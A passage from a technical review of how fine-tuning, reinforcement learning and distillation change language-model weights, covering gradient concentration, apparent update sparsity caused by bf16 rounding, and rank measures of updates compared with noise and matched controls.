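$$\sqrt{0.01\times0.98}+\sqrt{0.99\times0.02}\approx0.24.$$

The RoBERTa gradient is extremely concentrated compared with Gaussian noise, which has a ratio of 0.80 and only 8% of its energy in the largest 1% of its entries.

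Song and colleagues argue that the gradient is concentrated because a pretrained model already represents language well and needs to search only a few dimensions to adapt to a new task. In their account, the weights with large gradients mark those dimensions. Another possible explanation follows from the gradient being a sum over tokens. Each hidden state in RoBERTa-Large has 1,024 entries, and each entry multiplies one column of any weight matrix that takes the hidden state as input. If the same ten entries were much larger than the others on every input, nearly all of the gradient's energy would lie in ten columns, about 1% of the matrix. Pretraining could produce such large entries regardless of any later task. Checking whether the large gradient entries fall in a few columns, and whether those columns stay the same across tasks, would help to decide between the two explanations.

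Gradients are also concentrated in more recent language models, but less so. According to Sehanobish and Lovering, the top 0.05% of the entries of $B$ hold about 8–15% of the gradient's energy, against 0.7% for Gaussian noise. The excess over noise is smaller within a single layer, where the top 0.1% hold roughly 4–8%, against 1.3% for noise, so part of the concentration reflects differences between layers. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, large gradients are also especially common in the value matrices, which contain 0.9% of the entries of $B$ but 21–39% of the 10,000 entries with the largest average gradients.

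The two studies differ in more than their models. Each column of the gradient for $B$ is a random mixture of all the columns of $G$, so a few very large input entries would not appear as a few large columns. The mixing preserves only concentration over the rows, which comes from the output errors. The full gradients of these models may therefore be much more uneven than the figures for $B$ suggest. Those figures also do not determine the ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio, which could be as high as 0.93 even with 15% of the energy in 0.05% of the entries.

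Sehanobish and Lovering call the signal under GRPO "concentrated" in one passage and "distributed" in another. The same distinction makes these descriptions compatible, because the signal can sit in a few entries of $B$ while the gradients point in many directions from step to step.

Song and colleagues then trained only the weights with the largest gradients, and the method was competitive with other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. Ordinary training does not have this restriction. Under Adam, the 99% of weights with tiny gradients can move about as far as the rest if those gradients keep the same sign from step to step, so a quasi-sparse gradient is a poor reason to expect a sparse update.

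## Sparse updates in released models and the role of rounding

Released models contain updates that look very sparse. In a May 2025 comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored values before and after training differed by at most 0.00001. GRPO left 68.5% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeekMath 7B. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tulu 3 70B. The SFT stages they examined left only 6–15% unchanged.

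Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights, so the sparsity was not concentrated in a few layers. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small "subnetwork" and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

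These updates still have nearly full rank, because scattered changes almost never make one row of a matrix an exact combination of the others.

Later work confirmed the count but explained it differently. Most of the unchanged weights do receive gradients, and the number format hides the result.

### What bf16 can store

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the range that contains 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart. A weight of about 0.02 therefore keeps its stored value unless it moves by more than half that distance, or 0.000061. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so larger weights need larger changes. For a weight $w$, the change needed is always between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$.

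Under Adam, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at each step. In a GRPO run with a learning rate of 0.000003, one step is about a twentieth of the change needed to round a weight of 0.02 to the next bf16 value. If the software stores the weights only in bf16, it rounds every such step away, and the weight stays at 0.02 however long training lasts.

Most training software also keeps a 32-bit (fp32) copy of the weights, where small steps add up, and rounds this copy to bf16 for each computation. The bf16 value then changes after 21 steps in the same direction. If the steps go up and down at random, the weight typically takes about 400 steps to move that far. But a weight of 0.0005 can change in a single step, because bf16 values are much closer together at that size.

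Rounding can also turn a dense, rank-one update into a sparse one with full rank. Suppose fine-tuning raises every weight in this matrix by 0.00003:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.005&0.02\\0.02&0.005\end{pmatrix}.$$

Near 0.005 the bf16 values are 0.0000305 apart, so the two small weights move up to the next value. The two large ones stay where they are. The stored change is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0000305&0\\0&0.0000305\end{pmatrix},$$

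which has half its entries at zero and a rank of 2.

### Dense gradients and few visible changes

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and stored weights in the same runs in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using GRPO and a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of gradient entries were non-zero, but about 99% of the weights kept exactly the same bf16 value. The result was similar when they kept an fp32 copy of the weights.

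The sizes of the weights predict most of this. At that learning rate, a typical Adam step is visible after rounding only for weights smaller than about 0.00077, or 256 times the learning rate. In the five models, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights are larger than that. Even the largest step Adam can take with the settings used, ten times the learning rate, is only half the size required to be visible in a weight of 0.02.

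Comparisons over longer intervals suggest that mostly the same weights keep changing. If every step changed a fresh random 1% of the weights, about 27% would differ after 32 steps. In the experiments, under 3% did. Some weights may have changed and then changed back, but the low figure is roughly what one would expect if small weights change at nearly every step and large ones at almost none.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that raising the learning rate changed more weights, as the rounding account predicts, but GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005. The usable learning rates for reinforcement learning are therefore also those at which bf16 rounding hides most changes. SFT is usually stable at higher rates.

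The start of training confirms this less cleanly. As the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. The share then recovered to 99–99.5% although the learning rate stayed constant, so the learning rate isn't the only factor. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages settling.

The most direct test is to remove the rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which training entirely in fp32 eliminated the sparsity. Task performance did not improve, so the changes that bf16 rounding had hidden were apparently unnecessary for the task.

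This affects how to interpret the earlier finding that 72% of the weights in a PRIME run never changed. Comparing bf16 values can't distinguish a weight with no gradient from one whose steps were too small to survive rounding.

### When rounding swamps the update

Sparsity can also appear without reinforcement learning. In Altaf's first round of fine-tuning runs, which stored the weights in bf16 alone, 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded these runs and replaced them with runs that stored the weights in fp32, where at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. These runs used SFT, ordinary language-model training and DPO.

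Nobody outside the developer can retrain a released model in fp32, so Altaf estimates how much of the update rounding could have produced. The method adds simulated rounding errors to both checkpoints and takes the largest singular value of the resulting difference, which Altaf calls the rounding floor. Rounding error alone cannot produce a larger singular value, so any direction of the update whose singular value is above the floor must contain some real change.

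Of the twelve pairs with a computed floor, nine have at least 91% of their directions above it, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B has 78%. The last two stages of OLMo 2 1B are very different from these.

| Stage | Weights exactly unchanged | Directions above the rounding floor | Singular values above 1% of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39% | 13% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52% | 3% | 92% |

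Both updates have nearly full rank by the usual count, but rounding could account for most of the directions counted. The updates are less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, and rounding two checkpoints independently would by itself make them differ by roughly 0.2%.

Altaf's simulation probably overstates the problem because it treats the rounding errors in the two checkpoints as independent. If a weight hardly moves, it rounds to the same value in both checkpoints and the errors cancel. A direction below the floor may therefore still be real. Still, "sparse but full-rank" is a poor description of what training did to OLMo 2, since rounding could account for much of both the sparsity and the high rank.

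### Do the changed weights show a real preference?

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that rounding makes these updates look sparse, but argue that it does so by exposing a real bias in where reinforcement learning changes a model. They say bf16 amplifies this bias rather than causing it.

They first repeated the count with a test for exact equality in bf16, because a tolerance of 0.00001 is wider than the spacing between adjacent bf16 values for very small weights. Reinforcement learning had left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT 0.6–18.8%. Of two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, the one trained with GRPO had 68.3% of its weights unchanged and the one trained with SFT had 18.8%. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity.

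The individual figures are uncertain, because papers can disagree about the same model. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of the weights are unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both report about 77% for the same model and starting point. One possible reason is that DeepScaleR's developers released it in fp32, as Yu and colleagues note. A test designed for bf16 would then detect changes that disappear if the weights are first converted to bf16.

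The training method also does not reliably determine how many weights stay unchanged. Wu and colleagues found an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with 47%. In two models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, the share of unchanged weights fell steadily as reinforcement learning continued.

The main evidence for a bias is that separate training runs change the same weights more often than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues took five released models that different developers had trained from the same starting checkpoint, with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix. It would have been between 0.37 and 0.47 if the changes in the two models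 were independent.

Rounding can produce overlap of this size even if the runs have nothing in common except the starting weights. Suppose half the weights are small and change visibly with probability 0.9, half are large and change visibly with probability 0.3, and the two runs are otherwise independent. Each run then changes 60% of the weights, with 45% changing in both runs and 75% in at least one. The ratio of 45% to 75% is 0.60, while ignoring the sizes of the weights would give 0.43.

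Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were overrepresented among those that changed, and they attribute this partly to rounding. They also found horizontal or vertical stripes, where whole rows or columns of a matrix changed more often than others. Differences in weight size would explain the stripes only if those rows or columns had unusually small weights, which would be easy to check.

In their strongest test, they rotated the attention matrices or reordered the attention heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run's updates fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But a rotation mixes large and small weights, so it changes which ones have a low rounding threshold. It also changes the steps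 Adam takes. The test shows that the pattern depends on the starting weights, which both the geometry and rounding explanations predict.

Long runs provide a better argument that the pattern is real. After more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one model that Zhu and colleagues studied still had over a third of its weights unchanged. Even at a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.003, about fifty times the change needed for a weight of 0.02 to round to a different bf16 value. The steps of the unchanged weights must therefore have been very small or have mostly cancelled out. Cancellation would fit the near-zero cosines between GRPO gradients at different steps. In that case, bf16 rounding separates weights that drift steadily from weights that move back and forth with little net change. That difference is real, although the rounding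 is what makes the boundary sharp.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern differently. On-policy training keeps each step small, measured by the change in the model's output probabilities. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the step away from directions in which the loss curves strongly, and rounding to bf16 hides the smallest changes. They prove that small steps can only slightly alter a matrix's singular values and main directions. The result follows from the size of the step, so it would also hold for an SFT step of the same size.

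### Sensitivity of the output to each weight

Zhang and colleagues approach the question through the gradient, which rounding of the stored weights does not directly affect. They use the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's own answers are to each weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb E\bigl[(\partial_i\log\pi(y\mid x))^2\bigr].$$

Here $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to weight $i$, and the average is over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that the model itself writes. The expected gradient in SFT, reinforcement learning or distillation is an average of $\partial_i\log\pi$ multiplied by some training signal $a$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

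$$|g_i|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}.$$

In reinforcement learning, $a$ is the reward minus its average for that prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1, the first factor in the bound is at most 1/2, so a weight with low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient. In SFT, $a$ is the probability of an answer in the training data divided by its probability under the model, minus one. An answer that is 1,000 times as common in the data as in the model's own output has $a=999$, and the bound then permits large gradients for almost any weight.

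This fits a conjecture by Mukherjee and colleagues that the sparsity comes mainly from the training text. They found that penalizing movement away from the original model and limiting gradient size had little effect on sparsity. SFT on answers close to what the model would write itself also gave sparse updates.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why Fisher information tends to be low on a model's own text. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally has little effect on what the model writes. They prove that a token's contribution to the Fisher information is the variance of the weight's effect on the logits, calculated over all possible tokens using the model's probabilities. If "tea" and "coffee" each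 have a probability of one half, the variance is 0 when the weight raises both logits by 1 and 0.25 when it raises only one by 1.

They tested the bound on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with mathematics problems. Before training, 47.4% of the weights in the top 1% by gradient size were also in the top 1% by Fisher information, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then ran reinforcement learning on only the weights with the highest Fisher information, freezing the rest. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same sizes did considerably worse.

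So gradients are concentrated in a small share of entries, which can be predicted without knowing the rewards. This doesn't explain which weights Adam leaves unchanged, because Adam rescales every entry and a weight with low Fisher information can still take a step as large as any other. Fisher information would predict the updates of plain gradient descent much better. The frozen-weight experiment also shows only that training a few weights is enough, not that full training uses only those weights.

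### On-policy distillation

In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model writes its own training text and usually gets a single reward for each answer. On-policy distillation separates the effects of these two differences, because the model being trained (the student) still writes the answers but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. If sparse rewards cause sparse updates, on-policy distillation should produce dense updates.

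Yu and colleagues found that 64–83% of the weights were unchanged, to within 0.00001, in seven models trained with on-policy distillation. Six of their comparisons start from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two reinforcement-learning versions of it, DeepScaleR and JustRL, also served as teachers and generated the answers for the SFT runs.

| Training | Size of update relative to weights | Unchanged weights | Stable rank | Changed weights from the smallest tenth |
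|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 27% | 46.5 | 12% |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 0.07% | 78% | 16.1 | 30% |
| Distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 83% | 9.2 | 37% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 29% | 27.6 | 12% |
| JustRL (reinforcement learning) | 0.50% | 35% | 12.4 | 14% |
| Distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 70% | 7.1 | 23% |

The last column would be 10% if every weight were equally likely to change. After distillation from DeepScaleR, roughly 62% of the smallest tenth of the weights had changed, compared with 17% of all weights. Rounding should produce a difference in this direction.

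Yu and colleagues also tracked sparsity and stable rank over several checkpoints of two runs, both with JustRL as the teacher. During SFT, between steps 400 and 2,800, the share of unchanged weights fell from 43% to 29% and the median stable rank rose from 14.9 to 27.6. During distillation, between steps 30 and 150, the share of unchanged weights fell from 76% to 70%, but the stable rank stayed between 6.2 and 6.8. The two statistics can therefore change separately, since in the distillation run more weights changed but the update's energy did not spread over more directions.

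The two runs are hard to compare because they used different problems and different learning rates, 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for distillation. A weight of 0.02 needs 7 consistent steps to change at the higher rate and 62 at the lower. If each distillation step contained four optimiser steps, as the batch sizes suggest, a weight with a steady gradient could move about five times as far by the first SFT checkpoint as by the last distillation checkpoint. Both statistics are closer to the distillation values at earlier SFT checkpoints, so part of the gap may only reflect how far each model had moved.

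Yu and colleagues also tested whether the strongest directions are enough to produce the improvement. For each matrix, they kept only the top 1% of the update's directions and scaled them up to restore the update's original size. With distillation from DeepScaleR, the resulting model scored 41.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 39.4% for the fully trained model and 29.2% for the starting model. The same treatment of the SFT update reduced the score to 1.7%.

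The distillation result is good evidence that a few directions can produce the improvement. The contrast with SFT is weaker evidence, because the SFT update was already 17 times as large. The enlargement then multiplied the SFT update's strongest directions by about 2.6 in a typical matrix, compared with 1.9 for distillation. Those directions may have damaged the model because they became too strong.

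### Comparing updates of similar size

JustRL allows a fairer comparison between reinforcement learning and SFT because its update is unusually large, at 0.50% of the size of the weights. The update from SFT on JustRL's answers is 0.72%. Both updates exceed most rounding thresholds by a similar margin, and their sparsity is similar, with 35% of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 29% after SFT.

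In this pair, SFT also did not target "principal weights", those that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix, and reinforcement learning avoided them no more than SFT did. Yu and colleagues marked the top tenth of the weights by this measure and found that they made up 8.4% of the changed weights in JustRL and 8.5% after SFT, both slightly below the 10% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids these weights while SFT targets them. They also report that reinforcement learning preserves a matrix's singular values better than SFT does, but in this pair reinforcement learning altered them about 14 times as much as SFT did.

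The reinforcement-learning update (JustRL) is still more concentrated than the SFT update, over both directions and entries. Its median stable rank is 12.4, compared with 27.6 for SFT, and the largest 1% of its entries contain 27% of its energy, compared with 12% for SFT. The two updates are almost equally sparse, so sparsity cannot explain either difference.

This is a single pair of models, and their developers did not match the data, the number of steps or the learning rate. The two SFT runs in the table have stable ranks of 46.5 and 27.6 although they used the same set of problems, so the choice of answers alone may matter as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would be to train one model by both methods in fp32, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and compare the updates at equal size.

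Present evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes most of a model's weights, but usually by small amounts, many of which are lost to rounding in bf16. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, the sizes of the weights and how consistently the updates point in the same direction. The concentration of updates in a few directions is a more robust finding, since it appears even where sparsity does not.

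## Fine-tuning compared with noise and with matched controls

Updates from both SFT and reinforcement learning have a few strong directions. This pattern is evidence about what a model has learned only if training on other material, or on material with almost nothing to learn from it, produces a different pattern. In October 2026, Altaf published a direct test comparing fine-tuning updates with random matrices and with updates from several kinds of text under the same training settings.

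### Four kinds of text and two sets of preferences

Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text:

- 10,000 instructions with answers (SFT, with the loss on the answers only)
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order

The scrambled articles keep every word and its frequency but have no sentence structure to learn. All runs used the same optimiser settings and made three passes through about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2. The weights stayed in 32-bit precision, so rounding had almost no effect.

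In two more runs, Altaf trained the Qwen SFT model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. One run used the real preferences. In the other, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. Altaf also repeated the SFT, Wikipedia, code and real DPO runs with a new random seed and a new sample of data to see how much the results vary by chance.

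### High rank and concentrated at once

The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. The noise row is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

| Matrix | Threshold count (1%) | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
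| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Scrambled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| Half-swapped DPO update | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
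| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The SFT update's threshold count is only 2% below that of noise, but its stable rank is lower by a factor of 4.5. The contrast is larger in SmolLM2, where the threshold count is 0.951 against 0.996 for noise and the stable rank is 0.025 against 0.354.

A matrix can have a low stable rank and a high threshold count at the same time. A 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about 250 and a threshold count of about 987. Suppose we strengthen one direction until it holds 4% of the energy, roughly the share of the top direction in the Qwen SFT update. The stable rank falls to 1/0.04, or 25, but the threshold count falls only to about 959, because nearly all the other singular values still exceed 1% of the new maximum. Real updates have several strong directions. Even without its top direction, the SFT update has a stable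 rank of 0.126, far below the 0.440 for noise with its top direction also removed.

The threshold count would have shown more of this difference with a higher cutoff. With the cutoff at 10% of the largest singular value instead of 1%, the count is 0.787 for the SFT update and 0.964 for noise.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, described updates as "far from being low-rank". They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and tracked the 90% energy rank of the updates. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and it rose with further training. It was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

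For one query matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Biderman and colleagues needed about 2,000 directions to capture 90% of the update's energy. A Gaussian matrix of that size needs about 2,090, so this measure, which mostly reflects the tail of the spectrum, hardly distinguishes the update from noise. Their own comparison with noise modelled the whole fine-tuned matrix rather than the update. They added a weak Gaussian matrix to a strong one, found that the spectrum barely changed, and concluded that the spectra of fully fine-tuned weights are not unusual.

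Their optimiser, LionW, may also have contributed to the high rank. It uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, which weakens strong directions.

A high-rank update doesn't mean that the task requires one. Biderman and colleagues found that after four passes through a set of programming instructions, models trained with rank-256 LoRA solved 49.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining on code, LoRA scored 22.4% and full fine-tuning 26.3%. They measured the rank of updates only for continued pretraining, and they note that instruction tuning might give lower values.

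The pretrained weights are a stricter reference than noise because training has already given them structure. Altaf found that the SFT, Wikipedia and code updates are even more concentrated than these weights, with stable ranks about half as large in Qwen and a quarter as large or less in SmolLM2. These figures are averages, and the results vary by type of matrix. In Qwen, the stable rank of the SFT update is an eighth of that of noise in the query matrices, but about half in the value matrices. In the last feed-forward matrix of each layer, the update's stable rank is 0.139 and that of the pretrained weights is 0.135, so the update is no more concentrated than the weights it changes.

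### Does instruction data stand out?

In Qwen, Altaf found almost no difference between the SFT, Wikipedia and code updates, which suggests that a concentrated update is not a mark of instruction tuning. The difference in stable rank between SFT and Wikipedia was 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.010, and the other differences were smaller. Altaf obtained the intervals by resampling layers, so they describe variation within one run. The second seeds, which give a rough idea of variation between runs, changed these stable ranks by at most 0.0014.

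The choice of text had a clearer effect in SmolLM2. The stable rank was 0.034 for code, 0.025 for instruction data (SFT) and 0.020 for Wikipedia, while a new seed changed it by at most 0.0003. So the data affects the spectrum, but the stable rank for instruction data falls between those for two kinds of ordinary text.

Because Python files are long, the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,840 for SFT. Altaf then trained further code runs for about as many steps as SFT, which required more than twice as many tokens. The stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114 in Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 in SmolLM2, moving code further from SFT. Longer training on the same kind of text spread the update over more directions, as Yu and colleagues also saw between checkpoints of their SFT run. In Qwen, training longer on code changed the stable rank by several times the difference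 between code and instructions.

The remaining mismatch is that the SFT runs computed the loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token. The SFT runs therefore had fewer tokens contributing to the loss, even though all the runs processed equal amounts of text.

### Directions depend more on the data than the spectrum does

Two updates can have the same singular values and point in entirely different directions. To compare directions, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measured how far the two sets overlap, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are matrices with these directions as columns, the overlap is

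$$\frac{\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2}{16},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the energy. For two random sets of directions it would be about 0.02 to 0.04.

| Updates compared | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.33–0.42 |
| SFT, Wikipedia and code, in pairs | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.003–0.006 | 0.003–0.004 |

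Each cosine compares two updates, each flattened into one vector. Updates from different data overlap considerably in their strong output directions but are almost orthogonal to one another. Fine-tuning apparently uses some output directions whatever the text, and the text determines which inputs lead to them and with which sign. The cosine therefore separates the kinds of data much better than any of the rank measures, but it needs a second update for comparison, whereas rank can be computed from a single update.

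### Scrambled text

The scrambled articles produced the most concentrated updates in the study. Their stable rank was 0.042 in Qwen and 0.009 in SmolLM2, and in SmolLM2 a single direction held 21% of the energy on average. In Qwen, the scrambled and ordinary Wikipedia updates were almost equally large, so update size does not explain the concentration.

This makes it harder to interpret a low stable rank as a sign of targeted learning. The models could learn little from the scrambled text beyond word frequencies, and they predicted it badly, with an average loss of 5.4 in Qwen compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text.

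Altaf tested whether the strongest directions simply make frequent words more likely. In the last third of the Qwen model, the top direction's effect on each token's score correlated with the token's frequency at 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for SFT and 0.19 for code. The tendency is therefore not unique to scrambled text, and Altaf does not explain the result.

Another possibility is that the errors on scrambled text stay close to random noise, so the gradient stays concentrated because the activations are. Measuring how much of each update lies along the leading activation directions would test this. Altaf ran the scrambled-text experiment only once per model, but the gap is dozens of times larger than the differences between seeds in the other runs.

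A model learns some of the same things from scrambled text as from ordinary text. In Qwen, the cosine between the scrambled and ordinary Wikipedia updates was 0.068, not far below the 0.080 between two ordinary runs on different samples of Wikipedia. However, the scrambled run used the same articles as the ordinary one, which probably raised the first cosine.

### Real and random preferences

The DPO experiment compares models that learned a preference with a control that went through the same training without learning one. Altaf tested the models on about 190 held-out pairs of answers. The two models trained on real preferences ranked the better answer higher in 65% and 74% of the pairs, and the half-swapped control did so in 51%, which is close to chance.

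The updates from real preferences and from the control had the same size and nearly the same spectrum, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055 respectively. The overlap between their strongest directions was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two runs with real preferences. One could not tell from any of these measurements which model had learned a preference.

This is partly because exchanging the two answers in a DPO pair reverses the direction of that pair's gradient. A matrix's singular values and the overlap of its strongest directions are the same for an update and its negative, so they can't be used to detect the reversal. The signed cosine does change sign, and it was 0.084 between the two real runs but only 0.001 between the second real run and the control.

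The difference between the cosines is probably due in part to shared data. The second real run shared 16% of its preference pairs with the first, and the control contained the same pairs. These pairs push the updates of the two real runs the same way. When the second real run is compared with the control, about half of them push the updates in opposite directions, which largely cancels the effect of the other half. This could produce a gap between the cosines even if the runs learned nothing in common from their other pairs. Comparing two real runs trained on entirely separate sets of preference pairs would settle this.

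The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, which learned the preferences only modestly. Stronger preference training might change the spectrum in ways that this experiment could not detect.

### Released models and an unrelated pair

To see whether the pattern holds at larger scale, Altaf measured thirteen updates from released models with up to 8 billion parameters. In all of them, the threshold count was 0.91 to 0.99 and stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. The updates with the lowest stable ranks come from the small DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2, where rounding could account for most of the directions.

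Stable rank does not consistently distinguish instruction tuning in the released models either. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update has a stable rank of 0.280 in the instruct version and 0.194 in the coding version, so the instruct update is less concentrated. The order reverses at 1.5 billion parameters, with 0.051 for the instruct version and about 0.19 to 0.20 for the coding and mathematics versions. These models differ in data, amount of training and update size at the same time. The instruct updates are 8% and 1% of the size of the weights, while the coding and mathematics updates are about as large as the weights or larger.

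The mismatched OLMo 2 checkpoints have weights with a cosine of 0.00, but the difference between them has a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.336 for noise. The genuine SFT update of the same model has a stable rank of 0.080. A stable rank well below that of noise therefore doesn't establish that one model descends from the other.

Noise is still useful for deciding whether 0.097 is low. But a Gaussian matrix has less structure than training is likely to produce, so almost any difference between two trained models will look special by comparison. A claim about alignment therefore needs a comparison with training that has no alignment content. Altaf suggests updates from other optimisers as another useful reference.

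### An unchanged effective rank

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. The main evidence comes from what models write. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that alignment mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. They also closed much of the gap between base and aligned models by putting examples in the prompt, without changing any weights.

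Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared seven base models from the Llama and Qwen3 families with their instruct versions. They computed the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrix $W$ before and after post-training, which covers all the fine-tuning stages, and found that it hardly changed. One key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions, and the average was about 85% of the maximum. They infer that post-training "largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights", that the model therefore keeps its pretrained knowledge, and that post-training is superficial.

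Conclusions about subspaces don't follow from effective rank, because rotating all of a matrix's output directions would keep its effective rank the same but make the layer's outputs point in the wrong directions.

The measurement is also of $W$ rather than the much smaller update $\Delta W$. In Qwen3-0.6B, the norm of the update is 12.7% of the norm of the weights, so the update has only 1.6% of their energy (squared norm). An update that small can leave the spectrum of $W$ nearly unchanged, whatever directions it uses.

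Altaf added random matrices to Qwen3-0.6B, each the same size as the real update to the corresponding weight matrix, and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy | Change in effective rank of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base plus real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

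The random updates destroyed most of the model's ability to solve these problems but changed the effective rank by only half a percent. The effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether or not the model still works.

The version with random directions has exactly the same singular values as the real update, so its stable rank, effective rank and every other measure of rank are the same. These measures therefore cannot distinguish the update that produced the assistant from one that ruined the model, even when computed on $\Delta W$.

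Many of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit, but even among the answers they finished, only 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. The comparison with the instruct model is less controlled, because each model used the prompt format that suits it. When Altaf tested the real update with the base model's prompt and word embeddings, accuracy was only 19.9%, and 42% of the finished answers were correct. That is still far better than the random updates, but the experiment covers only one model and one benchmark.

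In all seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf examined, a random update of the same size changed the effective rank of $W$ 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did. Post-training therefore preserves some structure in the weights, though this can't be inferred from the unchanged rank alone.

A little algebra shows how much of an update the singular values of $W$ leave out. If the update is small compared with the gaps between the singular values, then

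$$\sigma_i(W+\Delta W)\approx\sigma_i(W)+u_i^\top\,\Delta W\,v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the output and input patterns of direction $i$ of $W$. Written in terms of these patterns, the update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million components, and only the 1,000 that link an input pattern to its own output pattern appear in the formula. The others connect input patterns to different outputs. Real singular values lie close together, so the formula is only a rough guide.

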